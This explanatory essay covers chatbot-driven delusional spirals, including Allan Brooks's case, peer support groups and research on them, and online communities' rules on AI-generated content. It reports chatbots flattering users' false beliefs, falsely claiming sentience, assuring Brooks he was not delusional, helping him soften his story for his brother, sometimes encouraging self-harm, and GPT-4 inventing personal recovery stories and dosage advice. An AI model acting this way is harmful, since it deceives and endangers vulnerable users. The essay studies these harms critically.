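In a *delusional spiral*, a user's exchange with a chatbot escalates as the chatbot affirms the user's false beliefs and the user becomes more convinced of them. Some people who have come out of such spirals now run a support group for others. Its moderators say it has helped several people recover, but most of the evidence is testimony. The closest trials concern alcohol and serious mental illness.

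### What other people did during Allan Brooks's spiral

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT about pi. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the world's encryption. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation and had no history of mental illness, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times story republished by DT Next. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how the people around him responded.

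Brooks had doubts from the first night. He had not finished high school, so he asked the chatbot whether he sounded delusional, and it assured him that he did not. He went on to ask for a reality check more than 50 times. He also sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. His best friend, Louis, told him he might be onto something and later came to share the delusion. The friends were judging the idea from the chatbot's own description, so their opinions were not very independent. They could have suggested showing the work to a mathematician. Reporters later showed it to Terence Tao of UCLA, who noticed that it blurred technical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

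The chatbot then urged Brooks to warn the authorities, and he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and many cryptographers. Almost nobody replied, and the chatbot told him this was because his findings were so serious. A two-line reply pointing out an error might have helped him more than silence, although the chatbot could have explained that away too.

By the second week, Brooks was talking to the chatbot for more than ten hours a day and barely eating. He told Louis to forget everything and tell nobody, and he sidestepped colleagues' questions. His older brother visited, was shocked and told him to snap out of it, but Brooks responded by hiding more. He told the chatbot he was playing things down to his brother, and it offered to help him write a more humble version of the story for his brother. The brother might have done better to ask what would change Brooks's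 mind, because Brooks still wanted someone qualified to check the work.

Brooks eventually consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini answered that if his theory were viable, he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May, he started a new chat and described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that it was real close to 0%. He spent the next half hour passing each chatbot's messages to the other until he accepted that none of it was true.

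Gemini succeeded mainly because it was seeing the story for the first time. When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. Louis had also followed the story as it grew day by day. A friend who hears the whole claim at once may therefore more easily see that it is absurd.

Gemini's success does not show that a second chatbot is a reliable safeguard, because Gemini's first answer had encouraged Brooks. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

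### How other spirals ended

James (his middle name), a man in upstate New York, believed ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. He kept the plan secret so that the company would not shut the chatbot down, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), a story by the American public broadcaster NPR. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone. Then he read a newspaper article about Brooks and realised within a few paragraphs that the same thing had happened to him. He sent the article to his friends, who replied with sympathy.

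The table compares his case and Brooks's with those of Joe Alary, Tom Millar and Chad Nicholls. Milton describes Alary and Millar, and the Straits Times' *‘I applied to be pope’* (2026) adds details about Millar. Nicholls's case comes from Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*.

| Person | What happened with other people during the spiral | What preceded the realisation |
|---|---|---|
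| Brooks | Friends encouraged him, and his brother told him to snap out of it | A neutral question to a different chatbot |
| James | Friends did not know how serious it was | A newspaper article about Brooks |
| Nicholls | His relationships with people close to him suffered | A television report about Brooks |
| Alary | His therapist called the police, and he spent time in a psychiatric ward | Programmers he had hired found that his project contained nothing usable |
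| Millar | He fell out with his family, entered a psychiatric ward twice against his will, and his wife left him | An article about a similar case |

No relative or friend in these accounts ended the spiral by arguing, although all five men had people around them and some of those people objected. This counts against the idea that human contact is enough. But the table probably omits cases where families succeeded early, because a man whose sister talks him out of a delusion on its second day is unlikely to join a support group or appear in a newspaper.

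The cases also show more specific ways that other people can help. Three of the men recognised their own experience in someone else's story. Such a story shows the reader that a chatbot has told a stranger that he, too, was uniquely chosen, which is hard to reconcile with being uniquely chosen himself. He can see this without conceding an argument about physics or consciousness. Alary's programmers helped by examining the actual files. Even the experts' silence helped Brooks, who eventually became suspicious because he could not believe that a message from aliens would be ignored by all of the dozens of junior researchers he had written to.

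### What 19 users' conversations contained

Relatives who want to challenge a delusional spiral have to compete with a great deal of encouragement from the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot conversations had harmed them psychologically. The team, based mainly at Stanford University, defined 28 kinds of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used an AI model to look for them. In a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, so the study's percentages are approximate.

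More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or affirmed the user. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The researchers also counted a message as sycophantic if the chatbot claimed to understand the user as nobody else did. A user who believes this claim has a reason to discount what their family says.

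When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

The chatbots often failed in emergencies. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide.

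The researchers selected all 19 users because their chat logs showed signs of delusion, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The study can therefore show what delusional spirals look like, but not how common they are or whether chatbots caused them. Many participants came from a support group, but the researchers did not study whether the group helped.

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people from an online community for those affected. One theme was rejecting the concerns of family and others, which suggests that Brooks's reaction to his brother was not unusual.

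### How the Human Line Project works

The Human Line Project, a Canadian non-profit, runs the best-known support group. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, was an entrepreneur in his mid-twenties when his uncle became convinced that a chatbot was sentient and spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital against his will. Brisson found little help for families, so he wrote to about 25 people on Reddit who had described similar experiences. About ten replied, and six of their stories involved a death or a hospital stay.

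The support group began as a chat among four people, including Brooks and a man known as Dex, whose marriage ended after his wife began talking to what she believed were spirits in ChatGPT. It had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and around 200 by January 2026. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, published some months later, reports about 400. These figures include relatives and a few researchers and clinicians, not only people recovering from spirals.

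The group has changed its rules in response to problems:

- **Vetting.** At first, people still in the middle of a spiral could join easily. Some posted long AI-written messages about their delusions or argued that these were true. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call. New members then write an introduction, and reading the others' introductions shows them how similar the stories are.
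- **Chat at all hours.** Members use Discord, an online chat service, where somebody is available day and night. The organisers want people to have an alternative when they are tempted to return to the chatbot, including at two in the morning.
- **Regular meetings.** There are four video meetings a week. About 20 people attend each week, or roughly one member in 20, so most members must use the group in other ways or not at all.
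- **A separate channel for relatives.** People who have just left a spiral often want to discuss their beliefs in detail, sometimes with lingering reverence for the chatbot. This can distress someone whose husband or daughter is still in one. Both sides can still meet in a general weekly call.

The group largely fits the definition of mutual support, although Brooks now works for the organisation full time. Its moderators say it does not replace therapy. Supporters use LEAP, a method developed for talking to people with psychosis. It starts with empathy and points of agreement.

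James told NPR that other members, unlike ChatGPT, disagree with him and take time to reply. He also finds it useful to hear from relatives, because he learns from their stories where his own spiral could have led. Members also share photos of pets and meals, make art together and remind one another to go outside. If company is part of what the chatbot provided, these activities may matter as much as the discussions of delusions.

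### Whether members recover

Moderators told Dupré that the group had pulled several people back from the edge of a breakdown. Some members relapse, and the moderators contact them to say they can come back. Brooks says they often return within a week or ten days. But Brooks and Brisson say they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt their beliefs. These people might have recovered anyway, so the group could look effective even if it had no effect, as friends did in the earlier example of the 200 teenagers.

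The largest set of case reports also doesn't establish whether support groups help. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the Human Line Project's website. About half came from the people affected and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. They found recovery in eight accounts and continuing symptoms in 30.

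Those eight accounts do not show that only 4% of people recover, because most accounts left the outcome unclear and people filled in the form to report harm. The clinicians also agreed only weakly about which accounts described recovery. Brisson, who runs the organisation, is one of the study's authors. Morrin and colleagues did not compare people who used the support group with people who did not. A trial with a randomly assigned waiting list could make that comparison, as long as everyone in danger got care immediately.

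Isolation appeared in 105 of the 185 accounts, including 84% of those from relatives, partners and friends but only 31% of those from the people affected. People who spend all day talking to a chatbot may not feel isolated, or relatives may write mainly about the worst cases. The form also asked relatives directly whether the person had withdrawn from others, which may have made them more likely to mention it. Whatever the reason, a support group that waits for people to describe themselves as isolated could miss many who are.

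### What trials of other groups suggest

The strongest evidence on mutual-help groups concerns drinking. The 2020 Cochrane review of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), by John Kelly, Keith Humphreys and Marica Ferri, covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants. Its main result was that structured programmes in which clinicians encourage people to attend AA made them 21% more likely to abstain continuously for a year (95% confidence interval 3% to 42%), compared with other established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. If 35 of every 100 people abstained after another treatment, about 42 would after one of these programmes.

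The evidence on AA is encouraging for people who know that they depend on a chatbot and want to stop. Like AA members, they can relapse at any hour and may need new company to replace an old habit. However, in the trials, professionals encouraged people to attend AA, while many people find the Human Line Project on their own. Abstinence is also harder for someone who needs AI at work. One of Yang and colleagues' interviewees refused to give up chatbots because they were too useful. The evidence applies least to delusions, because a man who believes he has discovered a new physics does not think he has a problem.

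Trials of peer support in serious mental illness are closer in that respect, but their results are less consistent. In 2014, Brynmor Lloyd-Evans and colleagues reviewed 18 trials with 5,597 participants. They found little or no evidence that peer support reduced symptoms or hospital stays, and some evidence that it increased hope and people's sense of recovery.

Later trials of peer support had mixed results on readmission. In 2018, Sonia Johnson and colleagues reported a trial of 441 people leaving the care of mental health crisis teams in England. Half were offered up to ten sessions with a peer support worker, who helped them complete a recovery workbook, and the rest received the workbook by post. Within a year, 29% of those offered sessions had returned to acute care, compared with 38% of the rest. But in 2022, Steve Gillard and colleagues reported a trial of 590 people leaving psychiatric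 wards. Within a year, 47% of those offered peer support were readmitted, compared with 50% of those who received usual care, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The peer workers in these two trials had training and supervision, and the participants were already in contact with mental health services. An online group run by volunteers may have weaker effects. It may also have an advantage, because its members have had almost the same unusual experience, down to the phrases the chatbot used. The psychiatric trials don't show how much that similarity helps.

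### Groups that reinforce the belief

A group can also make it harder to leave a spiral. In 2025, Adele Lopez described on the forum LessWrong what she called "spiralism", a loose set of mystical beliefs that people were developing with their chatbots and sharing on Reddit and elsewhere. They posted texts their chatbots had written, often about spirals and awakening, and some posted prompts that others could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar personality.

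These exchanges could look like independent confirmation. Suppose a woman suspects that her chatbot's talk of awakening is meaningless, then finds 30 strangers whose chatbots talk the same way. If they all used the same prompt or the same model, their agreement is almost no evidence that the talk means anything. It may still persuade her, and the strangers also become friends she would lose if she began to doubt again.

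Lopez's account relies largely on public posts, which do not show how many of the writers were deluded, how many were role-playing, or whether the communities made anyone worse. Other evidence suggests that such material is widespread. Futurism reported that a software developer searched for phrases from one woman's delusions and found hundreds of similar pages and manifestos. In Moore and colleagues' study, one user repeatedly pasted a ritual message into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot told him he had built a kind of consciousness.

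Both kinds of group offer company and stories that resemble one's own, so these are not enough to make a group safe. Safety depends more on whether members can question a belief without losing their place in the group. The Human Line Project encourages such questions about chatbots, but members who agree that AI caused their crises may overlook other causes, such as drugs or bipolar disorder. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing afterwards did not think he was psychotic.

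### When clinical care should come first

If professionals can disagree about a case like this, volunteers on a video call can't be expected to decide whether someone is ill, but they can recognise danger. Someone who talks of suicide or of hurting others, or who is too confused to stay safe, needs emergency help at once. Someone who hears voices, has hardly slept for several nights, isn't eating, or is still delusional after they stop using the chatbot needs an urgent medical assessment. Brooks says the group sees some people who no longer need ChatGPT because they find their delusion in everything.

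In Morrin and colleagues' sample of 185 accounts from people who contacted the Human Line Project, 39 mentioned a hospital admission and four described a death by suicide.

Medical treatment can work when argument does not. *You're Not Crazy* describes the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who, while taking prescription stimulants, came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her delusions resolved in hospital with medication, but she later went back to using chatbots. A support group might be most useful after discharge, by helping someone keep up their treatment and avoid the kind of conversations that preceded their illness. Alary had no such help when he left the psychiatric ward with a prescription for mood stabilisers. He asked his chatbot about his doubts, it agreed with them, and he did not take the medicine.

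Peers can also support relatives while professionals deal with the emergency. One mother told Dupré that she flew to her son, who was using methamphetamine and had grown paranoid in long conversations with ChatGPT. She spent several nights at the top of his stairs while he screamed in the basement. She texted suicide hotlines about him, and Dex supported her by text.

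## Do online communities' rules about AI-generated content work?

The Human Line Project began vetting applicants by video call after people still in delusional spirals posted long AI-written messages in its chat. Larger online communities can't do this for every newcomer, so they rely on written rules and on volunteers who remove posts that break them. Studies suggest that these rules change what people post, but it is much less clear whether they protect members from deception or bad advice. Volunteers enforcing the rules also sometimes accuse real people of being bots.

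### Bans, labels, conditions and deletion on sight

The simplest rule is a ban. Reddit's general question forum, r/AskReddit, forbids machine-generated content in the same rule as spam, according to a list of forum rules in *MoMoE* (2025). The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that German Wikipedia's editors voted 208 to 108 in February 2026 to prohibit text created or edited with a language model, both in articles and on discussion pages. Administrators can permanently block people who keep breaking the rule.

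Disclosure rules allow AI text if the poster labels it. For example, r/Suboxone, a forum for people who take a medicine for opioid addiction, encourages members to say when they have used AI, according to *Follow the Rules (or Not)* by Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026).

Quotas on AI content, such as one AI image per member per week, seem to be rare. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 80 creative forums on Reddit in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, and the closest thing to a quota was a rule that permits AI work under certain conditions. One of these forums, r/aiArt, protects AI work by forbidding members to question whether an image is AI-made.

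*AI Rules?* (Lloyd and Naaman, 2024) collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits (Reddit's forums) and found that most had no rule about AI, though the number that did had more than doubled in a year. Such rules were more common in large forums and those about art or celebrities, and less common in social support forums, where a bad reply could do the most harm.

Moderators also have to decide how much AI use to allow. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a moderator of r/AskHistorians considers it acceptable for an expert to write an answer in German and translate it with ChatGPT, because the intellectual work is the expert's own. A moderator who applied r/AskReddit's rule strictly might remove the same answer.

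### How Wikipedia's editors enforce their rules

English Wikipedia's editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to skip the discussion if an article shows clear signs that nobody checked what the AI wrote. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* gives the example of an article that still contains a chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Here is your article about…". Invented references are another sign. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor explains the change by saying that people can produce bogus articles quickly, so editors need to be able to delete them just as quickly.

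Deleting such text on sight carries little risk of a false accusation, because text written by a person rarely contains a chatbot's greeting. But it misses anyone who takes a minute to remove the greeting.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2 to ban the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. The previous guideline had covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use AI to copyedit their own writing, as long as it adds no content, and to help translate articles from languages they know well. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, said an AI agent can edit all day and night and cause far more disruption than a person could (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Earlier in March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several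 articles.

The copyediting exception is sensible but hard to enforce. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detection software on reviews of scientific papers. Two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, recognised 98.3% and 95.8% of the reviews written entirely by AI. All the detectors performed poorly on human-written reviews that AI had polished, so a moderator could not reliably tell permitted from forbidden use. Encyclopedia articles are a different kind of text, but an editor's claim that AI only tidied the wording would probably be just as hard to disprove.

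Wikipedia's editors partly avoid this problem by looking at a person's whole record. Under the Wikipedia guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, others may undo that person's suspect edits without reviewing each one. They can also tag an article if that person is its only significant author. If nobody removes the tag within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the article.

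Anyone can restore the removed text, but they must first check it against its sources, fix any problems and take responsibility for it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research which found that language models make complex Wikipedia tasks easier to start but leave editors to verify the results. Presumptive removal shifts that checking to whoever wants to keep the text. But some accurate text will disappear because nobody has time to check it.

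Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot. In Lessig's terms, this is architecture supporting a norm. Unlike a deletion, the warning reaches people before they have broken the rule. It is too early to tell whether any of these measures has made articles more accurate.

### What happened when Stack Exchange communities banned AI answers

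The best evidence on bans comes from Stack Exchange, a network of nearly 180 question-and-answer communities on subjects from programming to cookery. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and by April 2023, 18 of these communities had banned AI-generated answers, starting on different dates. Volunteer moderators used detection software and their own judgment to find such answers, removed them, and sometimes suspended the people who posted them. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) treats these bans as a natural experiment.

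The researchers first looked for communities without a ban that resembled those with one, comparing eight characteristics, including a community's age, its number of questions per day and whether it dealt with science and technology. This left 15 communities with bans and 85 without. For each week up to 8 April 2023, they then recorded three outcomes: the number of questions, the number of answers per question, and the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours. An answer counts as accepted when the person who asked the question marks it as satisfactory.

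The researchers estimated the effect of a ban with a difference-in-differences model:

outcome = *b* × (1 if a ban is in force, 0 if not) + community effect + week effect + error

The community effect accounts for lasting differences between communities, such as one always being busier than another. The week effect accounts for anything that affected all communities at once, such as Christmas. The coefficient *b* is the change associated with a ban. The table shows the results, with the coefficients for questions read as approximate percentages.

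| | Questions per week | Share with an accepted answer within eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| All communities | +13% | −3.3 percentage points |
| Outside science and technology | +22% | −6.7 points |
| Science and technology | +6% (not significant) | −0.7 points (not significant) |

The number of answers per question did not change significantly in any of these groups.

Ma and colleagues describe the fall in timely answers as 3.3%, but it is 3.3 percentage points. Only about 16% of questions got an accepted answer within eight hours to begin with, so the share fell by about a fifth. The number of people who got a timely answer may still have changed little. Suppose a community gets 100 questions a week and 16 get an accepted answer in time. After a ban, it would get about 113 questions and about 15 would get an accepted answer in time, so the main change would be that more people are waiting.

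The result for all communities combined is less certain than the result for those outside science and technology. When communities adopt a rule at different times, the standard method can compare late adopters with early ones, which may bias the estimate. When Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that avoids this, neither the change in the number of questions nor the change in the share with a timely accepted answer was statistically significant across all communities. Outside science and technology, the number of questions still rose, by about 17%, and the share with a timely accepted answer fell by 11.4 percentage points.

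The comparison also rests on little data from before the bans, typically about five weeks. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, show the risk by testing 66 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had launched on each. They found apparent effects as large as published ones, because different types of Reddit community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. One type was shrinking by about 18% a year relative to hobby forums. Drift at that pace would add up to about 7% over the 19 weeks of Ma and colleagues' study, which could explain part of the increase in questions but probably not all of it.

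To explain the increase in questions, Ma and colleagues asked two people to rate ChatGPT's answers to 1,612 older questions. Bans brought more questions where ChatGPT was less reliable and slower answers where it was more reliable. This suggests that people valued a forum more when it offered something they could not get from a chatbot, and that some contributors had been using AI to answer quickly. Questions outside science and technology also became longer and more subjective after a ban, which would make them slower to answer.

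The researchers also argue that bans attract questions in communities where people expect social contact, but their evidence for this is weak. The estimated increase in questions was 11% in the more sociable communities and 14% in the less sociable ones. Only the 11% increase was statistically significant, because the 14% estimate was less precise, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

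The bans reduced suspected AI answers. A detector flagged 3.6% of about 230,000 answers as very likely AI-generated. The rate was similar in both groups of communities before the bans. Afterwards it fell sharply, though not to zero, in communities with a ban and rose slightly in the others. The true fall may have been smaller, because some contributors may have rewritten AI text until it no longer looked like AI. This happened in ChatGPT's first months, and Ma and colleagues expect the contrast with technical communities to shrink as models get better at reasoning. A ban today might therefore slow answers about programming too.

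The study did not measure whether the answers were correct. An accepted answer is one that satisfied the person who asked, and a fluent but wrong AI answer could do that, so losing some of the "timely answers" may have done no harm.

### How well a crowd can tell what is real

Moderators can only enforce a ban if somebody recognises AI content. One Reddit forum, r/RealOrAI, exists to practise this. Members post images, videos or recordings, and others argue about whether they are real. In some posts, the person who submits the item already knows the answer and sends it privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the answer with a score for how strongly the comments leaned towards AI. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, compared the group's judgment with the answer in 285 of these posts:

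| | Group judged it real | Group judged it AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actually real (166) | 111 | 55 |
| Actually AI (119) | 24 | 95 |

The group was right 72.3% of the time. Someone who always answered "real" would have been right 58% of the time, so the discussion helped, but not hugely. The group wrongly called a third of the real items AI and missed a fifth of the AI ones. When it decided that something was AI, it was wrong more than one time in three.

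Over the year, the odds that the group would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. The group also seemed to get better at catching AI items, although that trend was not quite statistically significant, and overall accuracy did not clearly change. Members may have become more inclined to call any item AI, but more realistic AI images or a change in what people posted could also explain the rise in false suspicion.

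These figures come from people who enjoy the game and from items chosen for their difficulty. Only 37% of those who set a challenge supplied the answer. Accuracy could be higher or lower among members of an ordinary forum.

The most useful evidence was usually about where an item came from. A member might run a reverse image search and find the same photograph in a newspaper from 2015. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons cited evidence of this kind, while 70.5% pointed to something visible, such as odd fingers or a strange shadow. From February 2026, the bot also posted a short summary of the group's reasoning, and 20.6% of these summaries cited evidence of where the item came from.

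Elmas concludes that group discussion brings out the better evidence. The rise from 3.9% of comments to 20.6% of summaries citing an origin overstates this, because a summary covers many comments. If a thread has six comments and each has a 3.9% chance of citing an origin, at least one will do so about 21% of the time. But by the same arithmetic, nearly every summary would have mentioned visible details, and only 69% did. The summaries therefore left out many visual hunches while keeping evidence of origin. One good link can settle an argument among dozens of people over visual details, although a convincing but false link could do the same.

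The forum requires anyone who says an item is AI-generated to explain why. Other communities could easily copy this rule. It gives the accused specific reasons to respond to, and it may encourage people to look for a source before they comment.

### The cost of false accusations

Even a good detector will lead to many false accusations if people write most of the posts. Suppose that 36 of every 1,000 answers are AI-written, close to the rate Ma and colleagues estimated with their detector. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human answers would flag about 34 AI answers and 10 human ones. If it wrongly flagged 5% of human answers, it would flag about 48 of them, so most of the flagged answers would be human.

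People who write in English as a second language are more exposed to accusations of using AI, both fair and unfair. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research showing that detectors are biased against them. These writers also have good reasons to use AI to correct their grammar. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, a review of 40 large platforms' policies, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also warn that unreliable detection of AI text can lead to unjust penalties.

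Under Wikipedia's rule, style alone is not enough reason for reviewers to act against someone, because some people naturally write like a language model. Reviewers have stronger evidence if they check whether an article's references exist and support what it says. That check also finds bad articles by human authors.

Ignoring AI text can also harm a community, because members may come to doubt real replies. The studies of bans have not shown how often communities wrongly punish people or how many of those people then leave.

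### Whether posting a rule changes behaviour

Much of a rule's effect may come from posts that people decide not to write, which moderators never see. The Stack Exchange results are consistent with this, but the communities chose whether to adopt a ban, so other differences between them could explain the results. An experiment from before ChatGPT provides stronger evidence that a visible rule can change what people do.

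In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) worked with the moderators of r/science, a forum that then had 13 million subscribers. For about a month in 2016, they randomised whether a short message appeared at the top of each of 2,190 discussions. The message, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and said that the forum's 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion.

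Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following the rules, judged by whether moderators let the comment stand. The message raised that chance by 8.4 percentage points, to about 61%. It also increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average.

The message may not have saved the moderators any work. For every 100 newcomers who would have commented without it, 170 would have commented with it, and moderators would have removed about 66 comments instead of about 48. A forum that posts a rule about AI might likewise attract people who want human conversation, and then need more volunteer moderators.

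The experiment does not show that a rule about AI would work equally well. Jokes are easy to recognize, so newcomers to r/science knew that moderators could catch them, but someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer has a fair chance of going undetected. The message also both stated what the group expects and reminded newcomers how many people were watching, and the experiment can't show which mattered more. A posted rule will probably influence people who want to fit in, but it is unlikely to influence anyone who sets out to deceive the group, as the researchers behind the secret r/changemyview experiment did.

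### When a reply follows the rules and could still do harm

A reply to someone in a recovery forum who is tired of taking Suboxone and wants to stop could follow all of the forum's written rules and still put that person at risk. Mittal and colleagues studied this problem using 17,341 requests for help posted to five opioid-recovery forums on Reddit between 2018 and 2021. They had GPT-4 write a reply to each request but did not post the replies.

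The researchers listed the forums' norms. Some came from written rules, such as the ban on telling people what dose to take. Others were unwritten expectations, which the researchers inferred from earlier studies and from members' upvotes and downvotes on comments. Another AI model then judged whether each reply followed each norm, and three experts in substance-use research read 50 of the requests and the replies to them.

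GPT-4 did best on norms that set simple boundaries. It avoided advertising in 98.8% of replies and respected anonymity in 94.4%. But 35% of its replies broke the rule against prescriptive advice, some by recommending a specific dose, and only 5.1% followed the unwritten expectation to cite credible sources.

The experts also worried about replies that followed the norms. Members expect people to acknowledge one another's feelings. GPT-4's reply to someone who wanted to stop taking medication did this by calling the wish "completely valid", but it did not mention the risks. The experts said a good supporter would have gently asked why the person wanted to stop. A moderator applying written rules would have had no obvious reason to remove the reply.

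Another unwritten norm is to share one's own experience. GPT-4 did so in about 30% of its replies, using experiences it had made up. In one, it wrote that it had been through the process of quitting "subs", as members call Suboxone. Readers learn from a person's account that someone else has survived the same thing, so a chatbot's invented account gives them false evidence. If the man in the forum trusted the reply because of the invented experience, that would be manipulation.

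The study identified risks but did not measure harm, since nobody in distress received these replies. It also used a 2023 model and did not test human replies in the same way. People in recovery forums sometimes also tell one another what dose to take, so the 35% does not show that GPT-4 was worse than the members. It is also unclear how many replies in such forums come from AI. Ibrahim and Zaki ran detectors on 223,775 Reddit comments and found that AI-written comments had not increased more in forums for factual advice than in hobby forums, but that comparison did not cover emotional support.

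### Keeping AI text out and keeping members safe

The man's safety depends mostly on the content of a reply, but a ban on AI text is a rule about its source. The table compares how three rules would apply to four replies he might receive, assuming that moderators enforce each rule as written whenever they can tell that someone has broken it.

| Reply | Ban on AI text | Disclosure rule | Rule against dosage advice |
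|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's invented recovery story, with a dose | Removed if detected | Stays, with a label if the poster is honest | Removed |
| A member's true recovery story, with a dose | Stays | Stays | Removed |
| A nurse's sound general advice, translated by a chatbot | Removed if detected | Stays, with a label | Stays |
| A chatbot's message that his wish to stop is valid | Removed if detected | Stays, with a label if the poster is honest | Stays |

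Rules about content avoid one kind of false accusation because nobody has to guess who wrote a reply. They also apply to dangerous advice from people. But they miss the last reply, which is harmful mainly because of what it leaves out. A ban could catch that reply, but it would sometimes remove the nurse's advice too. With a label, the man would know that the reply did not come from a fellow patient, but a wrong dose would be just as dangerous.

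A recovery forum probably needs both kinds of rule, and members who will answer a bad reply as well as report it. The man is better protected if someone responds to the chatbot's message by telling him to speak to his prescriber before stopping his medication than if a moderator deletes the message an hour after he has read it.

Rules about posts don't apply to a member's private conversations with a chatbot. A ban could even lead to more of these conversations if it slows the forum's replies, as bans on some Stack Exchange communities seem to have done. A man in withdrawal at night may turn to a chatbot rather than wait eight hours for a person to answer.

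## Can a close-knit community hold to shared limits on AI, and at what cost?

Some communities try to limit their members' use of AI itself, which a forum's moderators can't do by removing posts. Several Hasidic groups have forbidden their members to converse with AI, Amish churches restrict the devices needed to use it, and in September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States limited pupils' use of it. A shared limit can make it easier to abstain because people don't have to do so alone. It tends to weaken when members need AI for their work or can reach it from an ordinary telephone. The limit can also do harm where leaving the community is hard.

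### Why it is hard to give something up alone

A student may wish that nobody at her university used TikTok but keep the app anyway, because if she alone deletes it, she loses the videos and also misses what her friends are talking about. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media*. They looked for it among more than 1,000 American college students.

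The researchers asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked the same question but told students to assume that the other participants at their university had also received an offer to deactivate. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university to deactivate. Students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on their answers with real money.

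| Current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others have an offer to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave together | 60% | 46% |

By these averages, a student who uses TikTok along with everyone else is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used it. Quitting alone would make the student another $55 worse off, for a total loss of $79. The student is trapped because staying is better than quitting alone, even though it would be better still if nobody used the app. For Instagram, the losses are $6 for staying and $53 for quitting alone.

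The result does not seem to come from a general dislike of phones, because only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without map apps. The size of the trap is less certain, since 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave but only 33% said outright that they would prefer a world without it. The sample was also self-selected, and people who already wanted to quit may have been more willing to join. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

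Leaving together can also make the alternatives more attractive. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok at once than if they left alone.

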